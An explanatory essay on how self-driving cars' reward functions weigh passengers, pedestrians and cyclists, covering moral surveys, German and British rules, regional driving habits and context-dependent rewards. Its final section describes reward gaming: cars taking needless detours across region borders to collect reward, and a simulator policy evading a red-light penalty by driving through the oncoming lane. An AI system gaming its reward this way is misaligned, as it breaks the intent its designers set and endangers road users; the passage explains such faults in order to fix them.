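| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, imagining a family member on board? | Median of 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects its passengers |
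| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below the midpoint in every case |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car? | Median of 21 if the government enforces the sacrifice, 59 if it does not |

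Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that regulation might be necessary but could also lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. As an invented example, suppose that for a given amount of driving, human drivers cause 100 deaths, self-driving cars that protect their passengers cause 20, and ones that minimise deaths cause 18. If half of all driving switches to the protective cars, there are 60 deaths. Requiring cars that minimise deaths would increase that total if it reduced the share that switches to below about 49 per cent. Such a small drop is enough because the two kinds of car differ much less from each other than from human drivers.

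The surveys probably exaggerate this danger. They asked people to imagine certain death for themselves or their families, whereas ordinary driving involves tiny changes in risk. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, driving in a way that was considerably safer for others raised the car's own risk by less than 9 per cent. A buyer who rejects a car that would kill her to save ten strangers might accept one that leaves cyclists more room. The participants were also paid volunteers surveyed in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change.

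Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 that cars could learn from people's votes. They used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. Their system uses each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome. It then combines these estimates into a model of the whole group, which can be applied to situations nobody voted on. In the simplest version, the group's weight on a feature is the average of the voters' weights.

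This average looks like the earlier weighted sum, but it counts voters' opinions about other people, where that sum counted people's own interests. Suppose 90 voters who never cycle would give a cyclist's risk a weight of 0.8 compared with a passenger's, and 10 cyclists would give it 1.5. Because every vote counts equally, the non-cyclists outvote the cyclists, who face the danger, and the average is 0.87. On the narrow street, the car would move over only if the weight were above 1.2, so it doesn't.

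Votes also depend on how the question is asked. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, report seven studies in which people's choices changed with the perspective they took and with whether they decided intuitively or after deliberation. A survey that asks people to imagine being the passenger could therefore produce different weights from one that asks them to imagine being a pedestrian. Asking each person to judge from both positions would reduce this problem, though it would not show which answer was right.

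Another proposal is for society to write the goals itself. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester have argued for "ethical goal functions", which state what society wants a machine to achieve, in a form the machine can use. Lawmakers would be responsible for the function and could revise it with experience, while engineers would be responsible for building systems that pursue it. The weights would then be public, and a cyclists' group could object to a particular number. Legislatures would find it hard to agree on the numbers and keep them up to date for every kind of road, and so far they have mostly written rules that avoid numerical weights.

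### Bans on weighing personal characteristics

When a self-driving car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a system that "does not factor in personal characteristics", in the English wording given in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. EU rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. A reward function that valued a child's life above an old man's in such a case would break these rules, even if most voters wanted it.

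The ban protects people from having a car judge their worth, and it is fairly easy to apply to age or sex. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that other cases are unclear. The clause does not define personal characteristics, so the term may or may not cover having just broken a traffic rule. If it does, the responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which gives less weight to people who caused the danger, could be unlawful in such cases. It is also unclear whether the car may consider how many people it would hit. The German government's ethics commission had opposed offsetting lives against each other, which suggests that the car may not.

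The clause also gives little guidance on how to weigh passengers against people outside the car, since being a passenger is hardly a personal characteristic in the way that age is. And because it applies only when a danger to life is unavoidable, it does not cover how closely a car should pass a cyclist in routine driving.

### Britain's draft safety principles

The British government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles on 17 June 2026, in its consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than that of the average driver. It lists ten principles, three of which directly concern whose interests count.

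Principle 6 says that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, including by "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This goes beyond minimising total harm. Suppose a fleet reduces injuries to pedestrians from 100 to 60 but raises injuries to cyclists from 20 to 25. There are 35 fewer injuries overall, yet cyclists are worse off by a quarter. As a constraint on the policy π, the principle could read

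R_g(π) ≤ (1 + ε) · R_g(human drivers), for every group g

where R_g is the risk to group g and ε is the largest increase that still counts as proportionate. At ε = 0 the fleet fails, and at ε = 0.3 it passes. The draft gives no value. Its explanatory text is stricter than the principle, since it says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The final version should say which of these it means.

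Under principle 7, vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. The principle mentions being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. This is compatible with the German ban, even though being especially considerate around children requires taking account of age. The German clause concerns whom to endanger when danger is unavoidable, while principle 7 mostly concerns preventing danger. A car can slow down near a child because she is more likely to run into the road, without valuing her life more than an adult's.

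Under Principle 10, designers should take account of the "specificities of the territory" where vehicles will operate. Comparisons with human drivers, and data taken from those drivers, should come from comparable places and circumstances. They should also represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so unlawful local habits would not count in a car's favour. A company that had learned its reward function from drivers in Arizona would need to show that the data suited Britain, though the principle does not state that it would need a different reward function.

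The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to show whether they meet such a target, and collision data can be collected only after the vehicles are on the road. The same shortage of data will make principle 6 hard to check, since injuries to any single group are rarer than injuries overall.

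Respondents to an earlier call for evidence in 2025 largely supported a principle on fairness between groups of road users. They disagreed more about the general standard of "careful and competent" driving. Some thought it too low for machines that never get tired, while others feared that a higher standard would delay the benefits. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms.

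The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. National Law Review remarked that the principles seem like common sense and are hard to object to in principle. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, supports the standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, and asks for further guidance and for the principles to be applied flexibly, according to context. Flexibility is useful for a car that has to cross a line to give a cyclist room, but it would also let companies decide more of the weighting. As of October 2026, the department was due to analyse the responses, and Parliament still had to approve the final statement before it could take effect.

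### What the law leaves open

Legal rules usually remove some of a car's options or set a minimum that every option must meet. For example, the 2022 recall removed rolling stops, however much time they saved. The car still uses its reward function to choose among the remaining options.

Suppose the law requires cars to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres. A car can pass her at that distance, or it can delay its passenger by 2 seconds to wait for a gap and pass at 2 metres. If the reward gives no weight to the cyclist's comfort, the car always passes at 1.5 metres. If the reward values her added comfort more than 2 seconds of the passenger's time, the car waits. Both rewards are lawful, and the manufacturer chooses between them. The British draft statement leaves explainability to other parts of the regulatory framework, so it would not itself oblige a company to tell the cyclist which reward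 its cars use.

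## How does driving culture differ between regions, and should the car follow it?

Regions differ in their written rules, such as which side of the road to drive on or how much room to leave a cyclist. They also differ in driving habits, since drivers in some cities make room for merging cars and drivers in others close the gap. People's moral values may differ too, for example on how much protection a pedestrian deserves when she crosses against a red light.

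These differences affect separate parts of the earlier formulas. Written rules limit what the car may do, like the cap d in C(π) ≤ d. Moral values affect the λ's, the numbers for how much each person counts. Habits affect how other people respond to the car, and so which situation s′ follows an action, but they usually don't change the cap or the λ's.

Suppose a car on a slip road can merge now or wait 10 seconds for a clear gap. If it merges and the next driver doesn't make room, it has to brake hard, which its reward function penalizes as much as 40 seconds of waiting. In a region where nine in ten drivers make room, the expected penalty for merging is equivalent to 4 seconds of waiting, so the car merges. If only three in ten make room, the expected penalty rises to 28 seconds, so the car waits. The same reward function makes the car behave like a local driver in both regions, as long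 as it can predict well what other drivers will do.

Driving laws are easy to mistake for local habits. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of driving habits around the world, lists Sweden's daytime headlights as a special headlight behaviour, although Swedish law requires them. A car has to obey that law whatever its designers think of local custom.

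### Recordings from three countries

In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) define driving culture as "an informal, conventional, collective behavioral pattern exhibited by drivers within their local driving community". They add that it goes beyond traffic regulations and sometimes against them. Their main aim was to adapt a driving model from one country to another, but they first compared recordings of highway traffic in Germany, China and the United States.

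The differences between countries look large. German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 kilometres an hour), while Chinese and American cars mostly stayed below 25. About 32 per cent of the Chinese trajectories and 29 per cent of the American ones included a lane change. Time to collision was most often around 12 or 30 seconds in China and around 17 or 35 in the United States. Lu and colleagues would read the longer American times as a sign of more cautious driving.

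Congestion may explain much of this. Lu and colleagues sort drivers into conservative, moderate and aggressive by speed and acceleration, and they describe no adjustment for traffic, so someone tailgating in a traffic jam can count as conservative. The third of Chinese drivers they class as conservative averaged about 8 kilometres an hour (2.3 metres per second), a speed nobody chooses on a highway. The equivalent American group averaged 11 kilometres an hour.

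Time to collision has a similar problem, because drivers in a traffic jam can get a safer score without being any more careful. In a jam, a car 10 metres behind another and moving half a metre per second faster is 20 seconds from a collision. On an open road, a car 60 metres behind another and moving 5 metres per second faster is 12 seconds from one.

*StylePredict* (2020), which compared traffic in the United States, China, India and Singapore, linked driving styles to traffic conditions. Dense traffic leaves less room for speeding. Two-wheelers and three-wheelers, which are common in India and China, move sideways more than cars do. Drivers who move between regions might well adopt the local style, so someone from Ohio could start weaving after a month in Delhi.

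A regional difference in driving is more likely to be cultural if drivers expect the behavior of each other and if the difference persists on similar roads with similar traffic. Crawling in a traffic jam is hardly a local custom, because drivers do it everywhere. To find cultural differences, researchers would have to compare, say, German and Chinese drivers at the same traffic density and speed limit.

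### Comparisons of particular habits

Dong and colleagues drew on published studies, blogs and experts. The table gives some of their comparisons, with the kind of evidence behind each.

| Habit | Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using the horn | Very common in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Italy and Greece; very uncommon in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, where the law allows it only as a warning | Mostly blogs and travel articles |
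| Flashing lights twice | Thanks or giving way in Hungary; a plan to overtake or merge in Germany; a warning in Italy | No study cited |
| Making room for a car from a side road | Common in China, even for drivers with priority; rare in North America | No study cited |
| Joining a motorway | Drivers mostly expect the joining car to speed up in the UK and to slow down in Germany | Study of the two countries |
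| Speeding in general | More than 55 per cent of respondents in North America and Europe; less common in Asia, Oceania and Africa | Survey in 32 countries |
| Speeding on residential roads | Turkish and Finnish drivers report it more often than Greek and Swedish drivers | Questionnaire |

The motorway comparison is the most useful for a designer. A German driver who expects a joining car to slow down may move up beside it, into the space where a car with British habits would accelerate. The speeding questionnaire is a good warning against stereotypes, since it groups Sweden with Greece instead of neighbouring Finland. But it measures only the speeding that people admit to, and people may be more candid in some countries than in others.

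The review has no measured figures for how often drivers yield to pedestrians, what gaps they accept or how closely they follow. Dong and colleagues report that American and Australian drivers typically keep a considerable distance and that Italian and Greek drivers travel closer together, but they give no figures in metres or seconds. A planner needs a specific figure because, at 100 kilometres an hour, following half a second closer means following about 14 metres closer.

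Some of the less rigorous evidence is also doubtful. The review's table of gestures lists the "shaka" as a Japanese thank-you and "hang loose" as an American sign from Hawaii, but both names refer to the same Hawaiian gesture. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that scientific comparisons are scarce, especially for lights and gestures, and that most rely on questionnaires or simulators. They call for a worldwide database of real driving.

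A country may also be too large for a single driving style. Dong and colleagues contrast New York City, where drivers set off as soon as the light turns green and honk at those who don't, with rural Vermont, where drivers wait a moment and rarely honk. A car with one setting for the whole United States would be too slow for New York or too pushy for Vermont.

### How people treat a machine

A driver may treat a self-driving car differently from a car with a person at the wheel. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Japan and compared the results with the team's earlier data from the United States. The experiments used two games in which points were worth money, with about 600 participants from each country.

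In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses whether each player gets 70 points or she gets 100 and the first player gets nothing. She knows that the first player has cooperated, so taking the 100 points is clearly exploitation.

When the partner was a person, 66 per cent of second players in Japan and 75 per cent in the United States chose to share. When it was a machine, 56 per cent shared in Japan but only 34 per cent in the United States. Yet 83 per cent of the Americans had predicted that the machine would cooperate.

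The other game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Cooperation in Japan was nearly the same with people (41 per cent) as with machines (42 per cent). In the United States, it was 49 per cent with people and 36 per cent with machines. Participants who had exploited a machine rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

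The American pattern seems to be typical. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes lower cooperation with machines as a consistent finding, now called the "machine penalty". Japan may be an exception, but the evidence for equal treatment there is weaker than the evidence for a difference between Japan and the United States. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap in Japan of the size they observed. They also used country of residence as a proxy for culture, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

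Karpus and colleagues apply the games to a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. Two cars approach from opposite ends and can pass if both slow down, but if only one slows down, the other can push through. If drivers made the same choices as the second players in the games, they would push through against a self-driving car that always slowed down in 66 of every 100 such meetings in the United States and 44 of every 100 in Japan.

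The experiment's findings may not carry over to robotaxis. The machine's points in the experiment benefited nobody, but a driver who pushes past a robotaxi delays its passenger. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that another person would get the money. Other drivers might therefore treat a robotaxi better if they could see someone in the back.

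When an operator's cars keep losing out to other drivers, the better response is to predict more accurately who will give way, and to slow down in a way that doesn't invite others to push through. The operator could instead make the cars pushier by giving more weight to their passengers' time, but that time hasn't become more valuable. Pushier cars would also impose on the drivers who would have cooperated, and on pedestrians, who didn't cause the problem.

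### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of moral values about self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, the website of crash dilemmas that Noothigattu and colleagues drew on. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In each dilemma, the car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. A session has 13 dilemmas. The website varied nine factors: people or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal or illegal crossing, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Because it varied several at once, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For age, the measure is

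ΔPr = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Its value was 0.49. When the young are on one side and the old on the other, that means people spared the young about three times out of four. The preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong.

The researchers had nine such numbers for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the numbers on a common scale and grouped the countries whose numbers were closest, which produced three clusters.

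| Cluster | Includes | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young, and weaker for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker for people over pets |

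The factors that divided the clusters most are of little use for a reward function. The German ban on weighing personal characteristics already rules out age and sex in such dilemmas, and few people would openly defend giving less weight to the poor. By contrast, the preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak and about the same in all three clusters. The main question for ordinary driving is how much to weigh the people outside a car against those inside, and the survey gives almost no reason to vary that weight by region. Krügel and Uhl's eight-country survey supports the same conclusion.

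The clusters also agreed on average about illegal crossing, but individual countries differed. People from poorer countries, and from those with a weaker rule of law, were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in these countries are used to seeing rules broken without punishment. In some places, another reason may be that legal crossings are too far away. Someone who lives a kilometre from the nearest one has little choice but to cross illegally, and a car that gave her injury less weight would put her at greater risk because of how the city built its roads. The responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would need to allow for this.

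### Objections to the survey

The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues accept this and advise policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. They argue that representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult to recruit, and that the clusters match cultural groupings already known from other research. They also checked six characteristics, including age, gender and income, among the 492,921 respondents who gave personal details, and none reversed any of the preferences. This suggests that having too many young men in the sample, for example, didn't reverse the results, but it can't show what people without internet access think.

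The dilemmas are also artificial, because the car knows for certain who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues concede this and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. LaCroix (2022) makes a more fundamental objection in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, arguing that using trolley-style cases to test decision-making algorithms misunderstands what philosophers' thought experiments are for. Philosophers typically use them to isolate a principle, and a principle that seems right in an isolated case may not be one to build into a car. The researchers respond to doubts about realism by saying that society needs to agree on such cases beforehand, however rare they are. That is a reason to have some policy for emergencies, but it doesn't make the survey answers a guide to everyday driving.

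Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine website found preferences for unequal treatment because it never let people choose equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When others could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did.

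In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in another study, and it cut the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Most people still chose equality on gender, fitness and status, but on lawfulness 53.1 per cent preferred to spare the people who obeyed the law.

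Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. These visitors still favoured the young, the larger group and people crossing legally. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and passengers versus pedestrians. Social status was the only factor on which the slider settings clearly contradicted people's choices in the dilemmas. They had favoured saving high-status people in the dilemmas, but wanted equal treatment when asked directly. The sliders started near each person's earlier answers, which may have kept some sliders there, although more than 99 per cent of the visitors moved at least one.

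So the choice of method matters a great deal for gender and status, and less for age. Even a perfect survey would not settle whether the car should do what most people want. Awad and colleagues say public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, but people's willingness to buy the cars and tolerate them on the road will depend on whether they accept the rules. This is a reason to find out what people think and to explain any decision that goes against it.

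The car shouldn't simply adopt local values. "The Moral Machine Experiment" reports that people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly favored saving rich victims over poor ones. A company that set its weights country by country from these answers would give the poor the least protection where they are already worst off.

### Why follow local habits?

A car that ignores local driving habits can cause trouble even when its values are right, because other people on the road rely on those habits to guess what it will do. If everyone in a town treats a flash of the headlights as an invitation to go, a car that flashes to warn people may lead them to move into its path. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner, which estimates how well others can predict the car, would count this as a risk to them.

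Following local driving habits also keeps traffic moving. If a car waits for a five-second gap where everyone else accepts three seconds, it holds up the drivers behind it, and some of them may overtake dangerously.

There is also a moral argument for following local customs, such as who usually yields. Experts consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that adapting to them shows respect for shared norms and values. A company in California has no obvious right to decide how people in Naples should share a roundabout. People in Naples live with the results, and their way of driving may suit their streets better than California's would.

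But respecting a community means more than following its drivers' habits, because pedestrians, children and other residents bear some of the consequences. One of the same experts said that self-driving cars should obey the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, as they do at some roundabouts. Under Britain's draft principle 10, a car likewise gets no credit for copying unlawful local habits.

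A self-driving fleet also changes how the people around it drive. On a narrow road, one car that keeps to the speed limit irritates the driver behind it, but if a third of the cars do, almost everyone has to. After a few years, a company's cars may make up a large part of the traffic that the company says it is only following.

### Does the habit coordinate or shift costs?

One possible test is to adopt a habit when it only coordinates people, and to reject it when it shifts costs onto people who never agreed to it. A habit only coordinates if everyone it affects does at least as well with it as with another habit they could share:

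uᵢ(all follow this habit) ≥ uᵢ(all follow the alternative), for every person i

The car clearly should follow the local meaning of a headlight flash. It hardly matters whether two flashes mean "thanks" or "I am about to overtake", as long as everyone in the area reads them the same way.

Agreement is harder to establish, since nobody formally agrees to a driving habit. A reasonable substitute is to ask whether the people who lose from a habit at one time gain from it at another. Drivers who make room for a merging car lose a second, and on another day someone makes room for them. But a pedestrian who doesn't drive never gets back the time she loses to drivers who won't stop.

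The rolling-stop feature that Tesla disabled in its 2022 recall copied a habit of many American drivers. The best reason for a car to copy a local habit is to coordinate with other road users, but this feature was meant for junctions where the car detected nobody else moving nearby. Rolling through saves the passenger a few seconds but endangers a child on a scooter if the sensors miss them. The habit was also unlawful, so the regulator didn't need to weigh these interests, but weighing them also favors a full stop.

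**Speeding with the traffic.** On a motorway, a car that matches the speed of the surrounding traffic avoids being overtaken constantly, and the people it affects are mostly other drivers, many of whom are also speeding. Even there, a driver who wants to keep to the limit has not agreed to have a faster car close behind. On a residential street, the habit fails the test because the neighbours get the noise and added danger without the shorter trip. Tesla's comparison with the median of the surrounding traffic leaves these neighbours out. Speeding would still be illegal where it passed the test, but passing would be a reason to ask the authorities to change the limit.

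In a field experiment in Portland, Oregon, Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins found that drivers yielded less readily to Black pedestrians than to white ones at a marked crossing. Few of those drivers would have defended this, and many were probably unaware of it. The bias doesn't help drivers and pedestrians coordinate, and it unfairly burdens Black pedestrians. Yet a system trained to imitate these drivers could learn it even if nobody intended it to. Hiding skin colour from the system might not be enough, because if drivers also yield less in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the system could learn the bias from location.

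In a city where drivers honk before overtaking, the horn warns people who might otherwise swerve, but it also wakes nearby residents. The car should be able to interpret other drivers' horns everywhere, and should use its own only when approaching silently would endanger someone.

The same separation helps with most bad habits. A car needs to predict that local drivers will run a light that has just turned red, even though it should never do so itself. Its model of other people should be as local as possible, including the habits no designer would want the car to copy.

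However, not following a bad local habit can occasionally be dangerous. Suppose a woman is waiting to cross a road with two lanes in each direction, in a city where drivers never stop for pedestrians. If a self-driving car stops for her, she may step out in front of it and into the path of a car in the next lane. Stopping would save her a 30-second wait, worth 17 cents at the $20 an hour used for the invented crossing. At $13 million per statistical life, stopping does more harm than good if it raises her risk of death by more than about 1 in 78 million. The car might do better to stop only when the next lane is clear.

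The woman at the kerb can't tell whether a car is driving on to protect her from traffic in the next lane or because its reward function ignores her interests. When the next lane is empty, a car that counts her interests stops, while one that has copied the local habit still drives on.

### Assertive merging

Merging in heavy traffic is harder to judge. In some cities, drivers edge into a gap that is slightly too small and rely on the next driver to brake. A car that refuses to do this can wait a long time. If cars on the main road arrive at random, at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is

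wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

When one car passes every 3 seconds on average, a car that requires a 9-second gap waits about 48 seconds. One that accepts 6 seconds waits about 13, and one that accepts 4 seconds waits about 4. In dense traffic, a slightly more cautious car therefore waits much longer, and so does everyone queuing behind it.

Suppose a car can merge into a 6-second gap without affecting anyone, while merging into a 4-second gap makes the next driver brake and lose 1 second. An assertive car that takes the shorter gap saves its passenger about 9 seconds. Where everyone merges like this, the delayed driver saves many times the second he lost when it is his turn to merge. On time alone, the habit seems to pass the test.

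Where drivers habitually push into small gaps, it is acceptable for the car to do the same only if it also lets others in. A car that takes gaps but then closes up to stop others merging benefits from the local habit without contributing to it. A reward function that counts only the delay to the car's own passengers encourages this behavior. If it gives a second of another driver's delay the same weight as a second of a passenger's, the car will take gaps and also let others in.

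The person who has to brake for a merging car does not always get the time back later. If a bus with 40 people on board has to brake, they lose 40 seconds in total to save one passenger 9 seconds. A motorcyclist could be thrown off by braking suddenly, and rarely makes a car brake in return. Cars merging from a side road or slip road must also usually give way to traffic on the main road, so forcing someone to brake may break the written rules.

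How closely the car should follow local merging habits therefore depends on what kind of vehicle is approaching. Where the law allows, it could accept the locally normal gap in front of another car, a longer one in front of a bus, and in front of a motorcycle only a gap that doesn't require the rider to brake. Local drivers might find this a little timid, but they could still predict it. It would also save most of the time that assertive merging saves, since most vehicles on the main road are cars.

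The gap that drivers treat as normal has to be measured in each city. But the fact that a city's drivers are used to cutting in doesn't settle how much a motorcyclist's safety should count against 9 seconds of a passenger's time, which is a moral question.

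## Is it better to write separate rewards or one context-aware reward?

A car that measures the normal merging gap in each city needs local data, but it may not need a local reward. Many circumstances change how a car should drive without changing what counts as a good drive. For those that change both, Knox and colleagues suggested either a separate reward for each context or a single reward that takes the context as an input. Before choosing between these options, designers need to know which contexts require one of them.

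### When context belongs in the reward

The utility of a drive τ in context c is

G(τ; c) = Σ wᵢ(c) uᵢ(τ)

Each uᵢ(τ) scores the drive on one attribute or for one stakeholder, and wᵢ(c) is its weight in context c. A policy's score is still the average of G over the drives it could produce. Context can therefore change the score by changing the probability of each drive, the weights, or which terms the sum includes.

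Rain can change which speed is best without changing the reward's weights, because it changes only the chance of a crash. In an invented example, a car has 1.2 kilometres of open road ahead and loses 1 point per second and 1 million points for a crash. The stretch takes 60 seconds at 20 metres per second and 80 seconds at 15. On a dry road, the chance of a crash is 2 in a million at the higher speed and 1 in a million at the lower, so the car loses 62 points on average at the higher speed and 81 at the lower, and the higher speed is better. On a wet road, the chances rise to 30 and 5 in a million, so the average losses become 90 and 85, and the lower speed is better.

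An urgent trip to hospital does change a weight. If each second counts three times as much, the losses on the wet road are 210 points at the higher speed and 245 at the lower, so the car drives faster again. The designer could instead replace seconds of delay with the harm that delay does. A minute's delay harms a patient with a heart attack more than a commuter, so uᵢ would change and the weight on harm could stay fixed. Either way, the reward depends on whether the trip is urgent, and passengers in a hurry have a reason to claim that it is. The extra risk also falls partly on people outside the car, so the operator should confirm the emergency before the car speeds up.

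| Context | What it changes | What the designer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, or drivers who leave smaller gaps | How likely each drive is | Improve the car's predictions |
| More pedestrians than usual | How many people each action affects | Nothing, if the reward already counts each of them |
| An urgent trip | How much the passenger's delay counts | Change a weight |
| A residential street at night | How much noise counts | Change a weight |
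| Horse riders on a country lane | Who is affected | Add a term if the reward has none for them |
| A stricter law | What the car may do | Change a limit |

A reward that specifies how to drive needs changing more often than one that measures outcomes. Abouelazm and colleagues found that some published rewards penalise the car for departing from a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, whatever the weather or traffic. Such a reward needs different targets for rain, fog and crowded streets. The researchers suggest calculating the target from all the relevant conditions, but admit that this could be difficult on real roads. A reward that directly counts delay and injury avoids the need for separate targets, as long as the car can estimate the risk of injury well.

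### A list is one reward with an index

A company with separate rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ for three regions can combine them into one function:

R(s, a, s′, c) = R_c(s, a, s′)

The context c is an index that picks a reward from the list. The combined function gives the same score as the list in every listed region, so you can't tell from a drive within one region which of the two a company uses. In practice, the two differ in how people write, check and extend the rewards.

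Separate rewards can require many more numbers than one context-aware reward. With 20 regions, 5 types of road and 4 purposes of trip, there are 400 contexts, so a reward with 12 weights would need 4,800 numbers. A single function could start from 12 common weights and adjust each one separately for the region, the road and the purpose, which takes at most 29 adjustments per weight, or 348 in total. This works only if the adjustments are independent. If noise matters especially on residential streets in one hot country, because people there sleep with their windows open, someone has to add an adjustment for that combination by hand.

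A single function can also share evidence between regions. Imagine that a company asks people how much they mind a car passing close to them. Ten people in a small town give an average of 4, while the average elsewhere is 2. If the company treats the evidence from elsewhere as worth 30 local answers, its estimate for the town is

(10 × 4 + 30 × 2) / 40 = 2.5

This is sensible if the ten people happened to be unusually nervous. But if the town has narrow streets and its residents really mind more, the estimate understates their interest. With 300 local answers averaging 4, it would rise to 3.8. Sharing data helps regions with little data of their own, but it can pull their estimates too close to those of larger regions.

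Separate rewards are easier to audit. A regulator can read the reward for its own region, and changes elsewhere don't affect it. If a single reward gets its weights from a neural network, retraining the network on data from Spain could unintentionally change the weights used in Norway. Writing the single reward as a table of common weights and local adjustments avoids most of this problem.

The car may also mistake its context. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that it is on a street where a pedestrian's delay has a weight of 1 and 40 per cent sure that it is on one where the weight is 3. A system that picks the more likely street uses a weight of 1, while one that averages the two weights uses 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If stopping would delay the people in the car by 8 seconds and save a pedestrian 5, the car should stop when the weight is above 8 / 5 = 1.6, so only the second system stops.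 A company could also average separate rewards, but a design that switches between them makes it easy to overlook the car's uncertainty.

One reward function with mostly shared weights is the better default, with a short public list of the weights that vary and why each does. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly favour combining terms for particular uses with broader ones. Separate rewards make more sense when two uses have little in common, such as driving on public roads and moving empty cars around a fenced depot.

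### What happens at a border

If rewards differ on either side of a border, a car can earn more by taking an unnecessary detour across it. Suppose the car earns 1 point per kilometre in one region and 2 in the next. A direct trip of 10 kilometres in the first region earns 10 points. A detour of 14 kilometres, with 10 of them in the second region, earns 4 + 20 = 24. Even after subtracting half a point per kilometre for time and energy, the detour earns 17 points and the direct trip earns 5.

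Rewarding only progress towards the destination doesn't fix this. The car could drive 1 kilometre closer in the second region and earn 2 points, then return through the first region, where moving 1 kilometre away loses it only 1 point. Each loop leaves the car back where it started with an extra point.

The designer can prevent such loops by giving every position a score and rewarding the car by the change in score as it moves. For example, the score could be minus the remaining distance times the local rate. If the car enters the second region with 8 kilometres left, its score falls from −8 to −16. Driving 1 kilometre closer raises the score to −14, and crossing back raises it to −7. Driving 1 kilometre away then returns it to −8, so the total reward for the loop is zero. Some methods of adding rewards guarantee that the same policies are best with the added rewards as without them, which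 Knox and colleagues call policy invariance. A simpler solution is to reward arrival and leave out the reward per kilometre.

Sisask and colleagues found a fault of this kind at traffic lights. In their simulator, a car loses points if it crosses the stop line while the light is red, but the line spans only the lane entering the junction. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies and found that in about 16 per cent, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would apply whichever lane the car used.

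A company that weighted injuries differently by region would also send traffic towards the people whose injuries counted least. Suppose a car can take two routes to the same place, and risk to pedestrians has a weight of 1 in the district on the first route and 3 in the district on the second. If the first route puts 2 units of risk on pedestrians and the second puts 1, the weighted risks are 2 and 3, so the car takes the first route and doubles the risk to pedestrians. This is a strong reason to use the same weight for injuries everywhere.

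The car also has to behave well as it crosses from one region to another. A policy trained for one region doesn't learn to prepare for the next, so it may reach a quiet zone at full speed and brake hard. A policy that accounts for the upcoming context can slow down gradually, but it can also learn to take detours that earn more reward. The rewards therefore have to be consistent across the border before it is safe to let the car plan ahead.

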